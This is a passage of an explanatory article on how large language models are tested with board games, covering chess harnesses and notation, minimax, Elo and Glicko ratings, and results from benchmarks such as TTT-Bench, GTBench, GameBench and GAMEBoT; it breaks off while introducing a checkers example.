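# Board-game benchmarks for large language models and what they show about strategic reasoning

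## How a language model plays a board game and how its play is rated

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text. It answers questions and writes code by producing one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers do not build general-purpose models to play any particular game, but since 2024 researchers have used Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, checkers, chess and less familiar games as benchmarks, which are fixed tests that many models take under the same conditions. Results range from losing to an opponent that moves at random to playing chess at about the level of a strong club player, and they depend heavily on the model, the date and the test set-up.

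### One turn of chess

The model itself has no board. A program around it, the harness, keeps the board, writes the position out as text, sends that text to the model, reads the reply and checks whether it contains a legal move. Suppose White has opened by pushing the pawn in front of the king two squares. The harness can describe the result to a model playing Black in one line:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1`

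This is FEN, short for Forsyth–Edwards Notation. David Forsyth, a Scottish newspaper journalist, published the original shorthand in 1883, and Steven Edwards extended it for computers in 1993. The line has six fields separated by spaces. The first gives the eight rows of the board, starting from Black's side, with a slash between rows. Capital letters stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's (`n` is a knight, because `k` is the king). A digit counts empty squares, so `8` is an empty row and `4P3` is four empty squares, a white pawn and three empty squares. The `b` means that Black is to move. `KQkq` means that both sides may still castle on either wing, and `e3` is the square the pawn has just jumped over, which matters for the rare capture called en passant. The last two fields give the number of plies (single moves by one side) since the last capture or pawn move and the number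 of the current full move. The mathematician Claude Shannon had defined a chess position by almost the same data in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950).

Suppose the model now replies `e7e5`. This is a UCI move, a chess move written as start square and end square; the format comes from the Universal Chess Interface, a protocol of 2000 that lets chess programs exchange moves with other software. The harness finds the move legal, updates the board and has a new position for White:

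`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq e6 0 2`

Real harnesses add steps to this loop. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gave the model three commands at every ply: one to fetch a drawing of the board, one to list the legal moves, and one to make a move. In the paper's sample dialogue, the model fetches the board and the list, then plays `e7e5`, so a single ply takes three exchanges. A model loses the game if it uses up ten exchanges without moving or fails three times in a row to give a valid command or move.

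After an illegal move their harness sends back an error message with the position in FEN. One such message rejects the move `b6c5` by a model playing Black, in this position:

`r1bqk2r/pppp1ppp/1N2n1P1/4pKb1/8/P4Q1N/1PPPP1R1/R1B2B2 b kq - 12 25`

The third row begins `1N`, which puts a white knight on b6. The model had tried to move this knight one square diagonally, but the knight belonged to its opponent, and knights can't move that way. Errors like this are failures of board tracking, the ability to keep a correct account of where every piece stands, which a player needs before it can reason about strategy.

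### Why researchers use board games

The rules of a board game are exact enough for a program to referee it and determine the result without a panel of judges. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced a public arena where models play one another, Google adds that a game gets harder as the opponent gets stronger. A written exam stops distinguishing between models once they all score close to 100 percent, but in chess the tester can bring in a better opponent, usually an engine, which is a program built only to play a game. Kolasani and colleagues used Komodo Dragon, an engine with 25 skill levels. The lowest is rated roughly 250, and each further level adds about 125 points.

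The other problem with written exams is that a model trained on the internet may have already seen the questions and answers. Chess has too many positions to memorise them all. Shannon considered a machine that would look up each position in a "dictionary" to find its move, but rejected the idea because he estimated that there were about 10^43 possible positions. A model can still play the standard openings from memory, because books and websites repeat them so often. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a model could memorise every position, because nine squares, each holding an X, an O or nothing, allow at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements.

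Chess has been a test for machines since before any machine could play it. Alan Turing devised a chess program that the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists* dates to 1947. No computer could run it, so he ran it himself with pencil and paper. Each move took him more than half an hour, and in 1952 he lost the recorded game to a colleague, Alick Glennie, according to History of Information's *Turing Plays the First Programmed Chess Game on Paper*.

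Shannon's reasons for starting with chess still hold for language models. The moves and the goal are sharply defined, the game is neither trivially easy nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares and turns suit a digital computer. He also observed that people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking. If a machine played well, they would have to either accept that thinking can be mechanised or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

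### Lookahead, game trees and solved games

Lookahead means working out replies and counter-replies before choosing a move. A game tree lays this out: the current position is the root, each possible move is a branch, and each reply to it is a further branch. Most trees are far too large to draw, but a Tic-Tac-Toe position near the end of the game has a small one. X is to move, and the numbers mark the empty squares:

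```
X | O | 3
--+---+--
O | O | X
--+---+--
X | 8 | 9
```

X has three moves, and O has two replies to each. The value is +1 if X wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if O wins.

| X plays | O replies | What follows | Value for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | X takes 3, draw | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | X takes 9 and completes the bottom row | +1 |
| 9 | 8 | O has completed the middle column | −1 |
| 9 | 3 | X takes 8 and completes the bottom row | +1 |
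| 3 | 8 | O has completed the middle column | −1 |
| 3 | 9 | X takes 8, draw | 0 |

X should assume that O will pick the reply that is worst for X. On that assumption, square 8 is worth 0 and squares 9 and 3 are each worth −1, so X plays 8 and the game ends in a draw. Mathematicians call this procedure minimax because one side maximises the value and the other minimises it.

Square 9 is a mistake for X because O moves next and can win immediately. It is tempting because it creates two threats at once, in the bottom row and the right-hand column, and a double threat usually wins. A random player, which is equally likely to pick any legal move, would miss O's winning move half the time, and X would then win despite the mistake. A win over a random player is therefore weak evidence that the winner looked ahead.

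A game is solved when someone has worked such values back to the starting position, which gives the game's result under perfect play by both sides. In the strongest sense, solving a game also requires a practical method for finding a correct move in every position. Tic-Tac-Toe and checkers are draws under perfect play, while the first player can always win Connect Four.

Chess remains unsolved. Shannon noted that every chess position must be a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but nobody had a practical way to tell which. He estimated that there are about 10^120 lines of play from the start, assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

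Researchers can label each of a model's moves right or wrong if the game is solved. Chess is not, so they rely on a strong engine, which estimates how far ahead one side is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

### How an engine chooses a move, and how a language model does

Because the full tree is too large to search, Shannon proposed a program that would look a few moves ahead, estimate a score for each position it reached, and work backwards by minimax as in the Tic-Tac-Toe example. The scoring formula counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of moves available. He warned that this count is misleading in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead only until the other recaptures. He also described two types of search. Type A examines every line to a fixed depth, while type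 B uses chess knowledge to follow promising lines further. The Computer History Museum reports that almost all software for two-player games uses one of the two. Programs can now search much deeper. Kolasani and colleagues, for example, graded their models' moves with the engine Stockfish, set to search 20 plies deep.

A language model's program contains no list of legal moves, no scoring formula and no step that forces it to consider the opponent's reply. The model produces the characters `e7e5` the same way it produces any other text. If it looks ahead at all, it does so inside the network as it computes the next token, or in text it writes before giving its move.

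The amount of that text varies widely between models. Developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, while non-reasoning models usually answer almost immediately. In the games that Kolasani and colleagues recorded, the non-reasoning model GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 6 tokens per move, hardly more than the command itself. The reasoning model o4-mini, on its high-effort setting, wrote about 5,700, which is enough to work through many variations, though not necessarily a correct one.

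### What the designer of a benchmark has to decide

A model can "play chess" on two benchmarks that measure rather different things. Every benchmark designer has to make the same few decisions, and each decision affects the scores.

1. What the model sees. The harness may send FEN, a drawing of the board in text characters, the list of earlier moves, or some mixture of these. Kolasani and colleagues left out the earlier moves, on the grounds that an engine can find the best move from the position alone and that a long history confused some models in early trials. Other harnesses include the history, and some also return the model's own earlier reasoning to it.

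2. Whether it gets the legal moves. With the list in hand, a model that has lost track of the board can still copy out a valid move. Kolasani and colleagues offered the list because too many models would otherwise have bunched together at the bottom of the table. Withholding it makes the game a test of board tracking as well.

3. How many retries it has. One harness may end the game at the second illegal move, while another allows a third attempt. Strict rules turn a good player with untidy output into a loser. Generous ones hide how often the model went wrong.

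4. Who it plays. The opponent may be a random player, an engine at a chosen level, a program that plays a solved game perfectly, or another language model. Maia, a family of chess networks that imitate human players of a given rating, offers something closer to a human opponent. Games between language models alone can show which of them is stronger, but not how strong any of them is by human standards.

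5. What is counted. Wins are the obvious measure, but a benchmark may also count legal moves, good moves according to an engine, or correct answers to set puzzles. Draws need care. If a draw is worth half a win, a score of 50 percent can belong to a model that wins half its games and loses the rest, or to one that never finishes anybody off. A forfeit after three badly formatted replies can go down as the same loss as a checkmate.

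These details can change the conclusion about how well a model plays. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves in the prompt instead of having the model request them, o4-mini on its low-effort setting improved its score against a random player from 73 to 97 percent.

### From results to ratings

A percentage means little without knowing the opponent, so many chess benchmarks convert results into an Elo rating. The system takes its name from Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master. It gives each player a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts the score between the players. A win counts 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. A player with rating R, facing an opponent with rating R_opp, expects on average

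E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R)/400))

points per game. Take a player with a rating of 1000 against one with 1200. The gap of 200, divided by 400, is 0.5, and 10^0.5 is about 3.16. The weaker player therefore expects 1/4.16, or about 0.24 points a game, and the stronger one the remaining 0.76. Over a hundred games that is 24 points, which might come from 24 wins or from 48 draws. With equal ratings each side expects 0.5.

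Chess federations adjust a player's rating as new results come in. A benchmark can instead fix the opponent's rating, which anchors the scale, and solve the formula for R, the rating at which the model's expected score equals its actual score. For example, a model that scores 75 percent against an engine level fixed at 250 gets a rating of about 441. Kolasani and colleagues did this for several engine levels together. The method fails when a model wins or loses every game, because no finite rating fits that result. The opponent has to be close enough in strength for both sides to take some points.

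Chance also affects ratings. Under the error formula that Kolasani and colleagues use, a rating from 30 games against an equal opponent has a margin of error of about 124 points either way at 95 percent confidence. Halving that margin takes four times as many games. Long games with reasoning models are expensive, so many published ratings are based on a few dozen games, and a 50-point gap between two models may be due to chance.

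Glicko-2, a later rating system, builds this uncertainty into the rating. Its inventor, the statistician Mark Glickman, wrote in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000) that Elo's basic weakness is treating all ratings as equally precise, whether a player has a long record or almost none. Glicko-2 gives each rating a deviation. A rating of 1500 with a deviation of 50 means that the player's true strength very probably lies between 1402 and 1598. The deviation shrinks as consistent results accumulate, and a player with a small deviation gains or loses less from a single game. A second quantity, volatility, lets the rating move faster when results turn erratic, because the player's skill may have changed. This is useful for human players, who improve, but a model with fixed weights does not learn from one game to the next, so the rating deviation is more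 useful for benchmarks.

Neither system makes ratings from different pools comparable. The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player in a pool would leave every prediction unchanged. The choice of starting values or anchors sets the overall level. Lichess, a free chess site, tells players in *Chess rating systems* that they cannot compare ratings directly across servers, because the rating systems, their implementations and the players all differ. The median rating on Lichess is close to 1500. Kolasani and colleagues give an average of about 611 for chess.com, a rival site. A rating of 1000 is therefore below the median on Lichess but well above the average on chess.com.

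The random player's ratings on two scales differ by more than 500 points. Kolasani and colleagues played it against four levels of their engine, a thousand games each, and calculated a rating of −122 on a scale tied to chess.com. Another list of language models, tied to Lichess, simply assigns it 400, the lowest rating that site allows.

### Two readings of a good or bad move

Even a precise rating only describes results, but most of the researchers who build these benchmarks want to know what produced them. Google says in its announcement that it is difficult to tell whether models solve problems or remember answers. For games, these two possibilities need slightly fuller definitions.

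Strategic reasoning is choosing an action by working out how an opponent will respond and what follows. A model that uses it to choose square 8 in the Tic-Tac-Toe position has in some form gone through O's replies and found that the other two squares lose. Pattern matching is choosing an action because it resembles what followed similar text or positions in training. A model could choose square 8 this way because many explanations of the game advise blocking an opponent who has two in a line. It could equally choose square 9, because the same explanations recommend double threats.

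## Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and Gomoku

Tic-Tac-Toe and its larger relatives, Connect Four and Gomoku, are among the simplest games that researchers have given to language models. In Tic-Tac-Toe, two players take turns marking squares on a 3×3 grid, and the first to get three in a line wins. Connect Four players drop discs into the columns of an upright grid with six rows and seven columns. Each disc falls to the lowest free square in its column, and the first player to get four in a line wins. In Gomoku, players place stones anywhere on a 15×15 board and need five in a line to win.

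Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and Gomoku are all solved games, and the first player can force a win in the latter two. A program can therefore grade each move separately, regardless of how the game ends. A move is correct if it preserves the best result still available. However, a model may have memorised the correct moves, especially in a game as small as Tic-Tac-Toe.

Connect Four is a better compromise. Victor Allis solved it in his 1988 master's thesis (cited in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, 2026), but it has about 4.5 trillion legal positions. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) uses both facts by generating new positions with a program and getting the answers from a perfect solver.

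### A tournament from 2024

In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions*, Topsakal, Edell and Harper (2024) had seven models play all three games against each other and against a random player. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Llama 3 70B from Meta. None is a reasoning model. Each pair played ten games for every prompt format, with each side moving first in five, for a total of 2,310 games.

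The three prompt formats differed only in how they showed the position. The list format gave the coordinates of each player's marks, such as `1,1; 1,2; 3,2`. The illustration format drew the grid in letters, with `e` for an empty square, as in the row `eXe`. The image format attached a picture of the board. Llama 3 could not process images, so it was not tested with this format.

The rest of the prompt gave the rules and requested a row and column number. It also included the instruction "Do not include any additional commentary in your response," which matters a good deal for the results because the models had to name a square without writing out any working. After an illegal move, the harness sent an explanation of the error and prompted the model again. It disqualified a player that made more than three illegal moves in Tic-Tac-Toe, six in Connect Four or fifteen in Gomoku.

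Tic-Tac-Toe is a draw under perfect play, so the number of draws is a quick check on how well the models play. With the list format, the easiest for the models, only 21 of the 210 games between two language models were draws. One game ended in a disqualification, and the other 188 had a winner, so the loser of each made at least one losing mistake.

Moving first mattered more than being the better model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 89 percent of its Tic-Tac-Toe games when it started and 17 percent when it did not. In Gomoku it won 94 and 26 percent. A first player who attacks will usually win if the opponent doesn't block, and the models often failed to block. Topsakal and colleagues found that in Tic-Tac-Toe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed an immediate win on 9 percent of its legal moves and left the opponent's winning square open on 20 percent.

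Models were disqualified far more often in Gomoku when they received the board as an image (168 of 210 games) than as a list (31 of 280). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the strongest players with the list, but with images it lost about half its Tic-Tac-Toe games by disqualification. When the board was drawn in letters, GPT-4 Turbo tried about 23 moves per game of Connect Four, and more than 13 of them were illegal. Most illegal moves in the tournament were attempts to play on an occupied square. These are failures to read the board, and they prevent a model from showing whether it can plan.

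The random player in this tournament was also weaker than usual because it chose among all squares, including occupied ones. It averaged about ten attempted moves per game of Tic-Tac-Toe, although the board has only nine squares. With the list format, 15 of the 35 games in which it moved first ended in a disqualification. Beating it therefore proves even less than beating a random player that makes only legal moves.

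These results are dated because the models are several generations old and the ban on commentary was a handicap that later benchmarks do not impose. The same lapses continued for a while, though. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes a game of Tic-Tac-Toe in which Gemini 2.0 Flash missed an obvious win against GPT-4o and went on to lose.

### TTT-Bench: new games of the same type

Topsakal and colleagues proposed that future tests should use purpose-built games, so that models could not already be familiar with them. In *TTT-Bench* (2025), Mishra, Liu and colleagues at AMD did this for reasoning models. The models answer 412 written questions, about a hundred for each of four games, instead of playing an opponent. Each question describes the moves so far by two players, Alice and Bob, and asks where one of them should play next.

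- Ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe is the familiar game, with the squares lettered A to I.
- Double Tic-Tac-Toe uses two 3×3 grids side by side that share a column, which makes 15 points. Three in a line on either grid win.
- The cube game uses the corners of two cubes that share a face, which makes 12 points. Four stickers in the same plane of one cube win.
- The square game uses a 5×5 grid of points. Four stones win if they form a small square, either upright with sides of length 1 or tilted with sides of length √2.

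Mishra and colleagues believe that the last three had never appeared online before. A program generated every position that can arise after a set number of moves, between four and seven depending on the game. It discarded positions where someone had already won or where the player who had just moved had a fork, meaning two threats to win at once. It then worked out the answer for each remaining position. If the player to move can win immediately, the winning moves are the answer. Otherwise, if the opponent threatens to win, the answer is to block. If neither applies, the answer is any move that creates a fork.

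The three types of answer require increasing lookahead. Finding a win takes one ply. Finding a block takes two, because the player has to anticipate the opponent's next move. Finding a fork takes three: the move itself, the opponent's attempt to stop it, and the winning move after that.

### One question in full

In one question about the ordinary game, Alice plays white and has stones on A, C and D. Bob plays black, has stones on B and G, and is to move. Letters mark the empty squares:

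```
○ | ● | ○
--+---+--
○ | E | F
--+---+--
● | H | I
```

White has no immediate win, because the black stones on B and G block the top row and the left column. But White threatens a fork. A stone on E, for example, would prepare both the diagonal A-E-I and the middle row D-E-F. Black has one move to respond before White can play it.

| Black plays | White's best reply | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
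| H | E | Black takes I and completes the bottom row | Black wins |
| H | I | Black takes E and completes the middle column | Black wins |
| E | H | Neither side can complete a line | Draw |
| I | H | Neither side can complete a line | Draw |
| F | E | Black blocks on I, White blocks on H | Draw |

The correct answer is H, which threatens both the middle column and the bottom row, and White can block only one of them. Most of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested chose E, which looks sensible because it takes the centre and breaks up White's fork, but it turns a won position into a draw. In the sample questions from the other three games, the typical mistake was also to block the opponent's future fork when the player could have made its own.

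A correct answer could also come from bad reasoning. The model LIMO correctly answered H, but its written reasoning included the mistaken claim that White could then draw by replying on I. It missed that Black would win by playing E next. It chose H because the move "puts pressure on Alice". The benchmark gives this answer the same score as one based on finding the win.

The answer key can miss winning moves. In another of the published examples, White has stones on A and H, Black has stones on B and C, and White is to move. The key accepts G and I, which both create a fork, but D also wins. It threatens the left-hand column, so Black must block on G, which threatens the diagonal C-E-G. White blocks that on E and now has two threats, on F and on I. A model that chose D for this reason would be marked wrong, because the key doesn't check for forks that take more than one move to create.

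Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, removed this problem by solving all four games with a recursive minimax search to the end of each game. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 200 positions from each game, once with written reasoning and once without. Written reasoning clearly improved the model's accuracy at ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe, but in the three new games it made little difference to accuracy or reduced it. One explanation is that written reasoning helps a small model most where its training text contained many worked examples, though results from a single model with 8 billion parameters are weak evidence for that.

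### Easy games and hard mathematics

TTT-Bench drew attention because its scores were reported alongside scores on two mathematics tests: MATH 500, which consists of high-school problems, and AIME 2024, which comes from a difficult American competition. Mishra and colleagues tested 26 open-weight reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, taking 16 answers to each question. They also tested two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, taking one answer to each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

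| Model | Ordinary | Double | Cubes | Squares | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.9 | 72.0 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 79.8 | 97.3 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 79.6 | 83.0 | 52.2 | 75.0 | 79.6 | 97.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.0 | 78.1 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 79.2 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.2 | 29.3 | 31.9 | 47.7 | 54.4 | 92.1 |

On average the models scored 41 percentage points lower on TTT-Bench than on MATH 500 and 5 points lower than on AIME 2024. Mishra and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have a fundamental gap in simple strategic thinking. The unfamiliar games pulled the average below AIME, since the models scored about 9 points higher on ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe than on AIME. But guessing is far more likely to succeed on these questions. An ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe question leaves only four or five empty squares, so a blind guess is right at least a fifth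 of the time, while an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

Scores by answer type are better evidence about lookahead than the averages. In double Tic-Tac-Toe, QwQ-32B found 96 percent of immediate wins and 96 percent of blocks, but only 51 percent of forks. In the square game it found 37 percent of forks. Most of the other models showed the same drop on forks, which require looking three plies ahead.

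The cube game is an exception. Scores were low for all three types of answer, which may be partly due to the wording of the question. It says that four stickers "on the same plane" win, and the answer key counts diagonal slices through a cube as well as its faces. A reader who considers only faces will get many of these questions wrong for reasons unrelated to strategy. Mishra and colleagues also acknowledge that describing a spatial game in text may make it harder. They call the games trivial for humans but report no human scores, and it is not obvious that most people would do well at the cube game from a paragraph of text.

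The models wrote about as much on the TTT-Bench questions as on AIME problems, so their failures were not due to too little working. Much of their working on TTT-Bench was repetitive, and the larger models generally scored higher while writing less.

### Where models stood in 2026

In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, published in August, Rada and Lisý (2026) had nine models each play 100 complete games of Tic-Tac-Toe against a perfect opponent. They graded every move except in positions where all legal moves were equally good. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes and drew all 100 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose an optimal move 98 percent of the time and lost four games, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 did so 96 percent of the time and lost nine. The small GPT-5 nano chose an optimal move 88 percent of the time and lost 22 games, and two more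 ended in illegal moves. A single wrong move is enough to lose to a perfect opponent, so a model that makes only a few per hundred still loses several games.

To find out whether the models were only remembering Tic-Tac-Toe, Rada and Lisý disguised it. In one version the players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is Tic-Tac-Toe exactly, as the following arrangement shows:

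```
2 | 7 | 6
--+---+--
9 | 5 | 1
--+---+--
4 | 3 | 8
```

Every row, column and diagonal of the well-known magic square adds up to 15, and no other three of its numbers do. A second version adds 5 to each number, which raises the target to 30 and makes the square harder to recognize. A third turns the game into a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in three jumps. The percentages below give the share of moves that were optimal.

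| Model | Ordinary | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |

Disguising the game hardly affected how well the strongest models played. That counts against the idea that they play from a memorised table of board positions, though they might still have recognised the game and translated it back. In every version, at least 83 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning summaries mentioned Tic-Tac-Toe. The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are more informative, because it played the sum-to-30 game almost perfectly even though only about a quarter of its summaries mentioned Tic-Tac-Toe. Its play became much worse in the river story, so this ability had limits. Rada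 and Lisý accept that their test does not cleanly separate reasoning from recall, since a model can recognise a game without mentioning it.

They also varied how much the models wrote before moving. GPT-5 mini chose an optimal move 76 percent of the time at low effort, with about 350 tokens per move, and 92 percent of the time at high effort, with about 1,900. The models in the 2024 tournament therefore probably lost some games because of the ban on commentary.

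Practice also helped. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5 nano review each move after a game and condense the reviews into a short list of general rules, which they then added to its prompt. After 100 practice games, the model at medium effort chose an optimal move 97 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent without the rules.

In Connect Four, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against a random player, usually in five or six moves. Each then lost all ten against a program using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out moves by playing many random games to the end and favours those that turn out well. The program ran 5,000 of these simulations per move, enough for strong but imperfect play. The models lasted about ten moves on average, whereas a perfectly played game ends on the 41st ply, after about twenty moves each. Because the sample was small, a model that lost all ten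 games could still have a true win rate of up to 28 percent. Rada and Lisý did not grade individual Connect Four moves, although perfect solvers for the game exist, so their results do not show which moves were mistakes.

A ranking based only on games between language models would have hidden this weakness. In Ramp Labs' *Which Language Model Masters Connect Four?*, an undated company experiment, GPT-5 on its high-effort setting won all 14 of its games against seven other models, including o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That makes it the best of the group but doesn't show how it would do against a competent search program.

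Limited lookahead is probably a bigger cause of the Connect Four losses than poor board tracking. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the complete Connect Four position after ten further steps in 95 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent in chess. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) covers 1,404 games among 27 models at a version of four-in-a-row in which pieces do not fall. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, GPT-5 converted 9,696 pieces of reasoning into trees of the moves and replies that the model had considered, and these trees showed short-sighted planning.

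## Test suites that mix many games

Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four involve no luck, hidden information or negotiation. In 2024, researchers began building suites that run the same models on eight, nine or ten games to test a wider range of abilities. A suite can show whether a model that plays one game well also plays others well, but its designers must decide how to combine results from very different games.

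### Games with and without luck

*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses ten games and groups them by whether they involve chance or hidden information. Four involve neither: Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Nim (players remove objects from piles) and Breakthrough (each side tries to get a piece across the board). Five involve at least one: Kuhn Poker (played with only three cards), Liar's Dice, a sealed-bid auction, a negotiation over a set of items, and the dice game Pig. The tenth is the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to betray each other, each without knowing the other's choice.

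The main opponent was a program using Monte Carlo tree search with 1,000 simulations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it was tit-for-tat, a strategy that repeats whatever the other player did last. Each model played 50 matches per opponent and moved first in half of them. The score compares the points of the two sides:

score = (model's points − opponent's points) / (model's points + opponent's points)

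A model that wins 10 matches, draws 5 and loses 35 has 12.5 points to its opponent's 37.5, which gives a score of −0.5. A score of −1 means the model lost every match, and 0 means both sides earned the same number of points.

The models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. In the four games without luck, all of them did clearly better than a random player, but against the search program they scored about −1 and won almost no matches. In most of the other games they scored close to 0, though in Liar's Dice they scored near −1. In Kuhn Poker, GPT-4 did better than the search program. Duan and colleagues conclude that language models fail at deterministic games with full information but are competitive where chance is involved.

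The second half of that conclusion is weak because luck pulls every score towards 0. In Kuhn Poker, the worse player often holds the better card, and even between equal players, 50 matches leave a margin of error of about 0.28 either way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a score near 0 is practically guaranteed however the model plays. Tit-for-tat answers each betrayal with one of its own, so the two totals can never differ by more than the gain from one unanswered betrayal.

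*GENSTRAT* (2026) offers better evidence on hidden information. It describes a program that generates new betting games, which no model can have seen before, and a tournament in which twelve models played 50 of them. The equilibrium value, the average result that a perfect player can secure against any opponent, is known for 27 solved games. The strongest models achieved this value, which luck does not explain, while weaker ones lost to equilibrium play.

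Duan and colleagues also checked 157 of GPT-4's turns by hand for mistakes. The most common, at 45 percent, was making a sensible plan and then a move that did not carry it out. In Breakthrough, for example, GPT-4 planned to fend off an attack at the front and then moved a piece at the back that could not help. In 33 percent of cases it overlooked an immediate win or loss. Overconfidence accounted for 16 percent, and misreading the board and faulty arithmetic for 10 percent each. The figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some mistakes must be counted in two categories.

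Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to think step by step, made little difference. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 averaged 0.13 with or without it, Llama 3 70B rose from 0.04 to 0.07, and CodeLlama 34B fell from −0.01 to −0.09. None of these is a reasoning model, so the result has little bearing on today's leading models.

### Games with little written advice

Most of the games in GTBench are the subject of countless web pages. Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *GAMEBENCH*, looked for games that a model could not have learned from advice in its training text. They excluded any game with a published strategy guide or an online forum devoted to playing it better. That left nine:

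- *Air, Land, Sea*, *Arctic Scavengers*, *Hive*, *Santorini* and *Sea Battle*, which all involve abstract strategy
- *Codenames*, in which players give one-word clues to a partner
- *Pit*, a trading game
- *Are You the Traitor?* and *Two Rooms and a Boom*, in which players have secret roles

GameBench tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their own and with two scaffolds, which are procedures built around a model to improve its answers. One was chain-of-thought prompting. The other, Reasoning via Planning, has the model predict the positions its moves would lead to and runs a tree search over those predictions, here two steps deep.

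| Player | Overall rating | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 with chain-of-thought | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with planning | −0.10 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Random player | −0.50 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | −0.89 | 0.31 |

The ratings work like Elo ratings, except that one point equals about 174 Elo points. At these ratings, the human would be expected to score about 83 percent against GPT-4 with chain-of-thought, and plain GPT-4 only about 40 percent against the random player.

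A player has to choose bad moves fairly consistently to do worse than random. Costarelli and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low rating mainly to *Sea Battle*, where they write that it lost every match, though their table gives it a score of 0.20 in that game. The table suggests that other games also lowered the rating, since GPT-4 scored 0 in *Air, Land, Sea* and 0.31 in *Pit*, where the random player scored 0.50.

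Chain-of-thought prompting helped both models, and GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5. Planning, a more elaborate method, helped GPT-4 less than chain-of-thought did. Costarelli and colleagues suggest that errors may have accumulated. The model predicts each new position from one it has already predicted, so a mistake about the rules or the board at the first step spoils the second. They also think that a two-step search may have been too shallow.

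The human baseline comes from one person, a co-creator of the benchmark, who played a small number of matches and brought in a friend for *Codenames*. This person skipped the two games with secret roles because they knew too much about the setup, but the table of ratings by game includes a human rating for both. The result shows that someone who knew the games well could beat these models, but it is weak evidence of how an average player would do.

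The games may also have been more familiar to GPT-4 than intended. It could identify all of them and explain their rules when asked, and Costarelli and colleagues could not tell whether its training data included advice on strategy. They propose testing this by adding a strategy guide to the prompt and measuring how much the model improves. A large improvement would suggest that the advice was new to the model.

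### Checkers, marked step by step

A final score does not show whether a model misread the board or read it correctly but did not look far enough ahead. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) therefore also marks the steps that lead to a move. Before each move, the model had to answer two or three set questions in a fixed format, and a program checked the answers. The suite has eight games: checkers, Othello, Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Texas Hold'em, a negotiation game and the video games Pong and Surround. Each of the 17 models tested played 20 matches against every other model in each game.

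In checkers, two players start with twelve pieces each on the dark squares of an 8×8 board. Pieces move one square diagonally forward and capture by jumping over an enemy piece to the empty square behind it. Players must capture when they can, and one piece can make several jumps in a turn. A piece that reaches the far row becomes a king and can also move backwards.

Lin and colleagues' prompt contains these rules, the position, a list of the legal moves and a short course in strategy. The model has to name every move that creates a king, every move that loses a piece for nothing, and every move that sets up a "two-for-one shot", which sacrifices one piece to win two. It does not have to name the pieces that can capture, because whenever a capture is possible, the list of legal moves contains only captures.

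The prompt illustrates the two-for-one shot with this position. It is Black's (`b`) turn. Black moves up the board towards row 0, and White (`w`) moves down.

```
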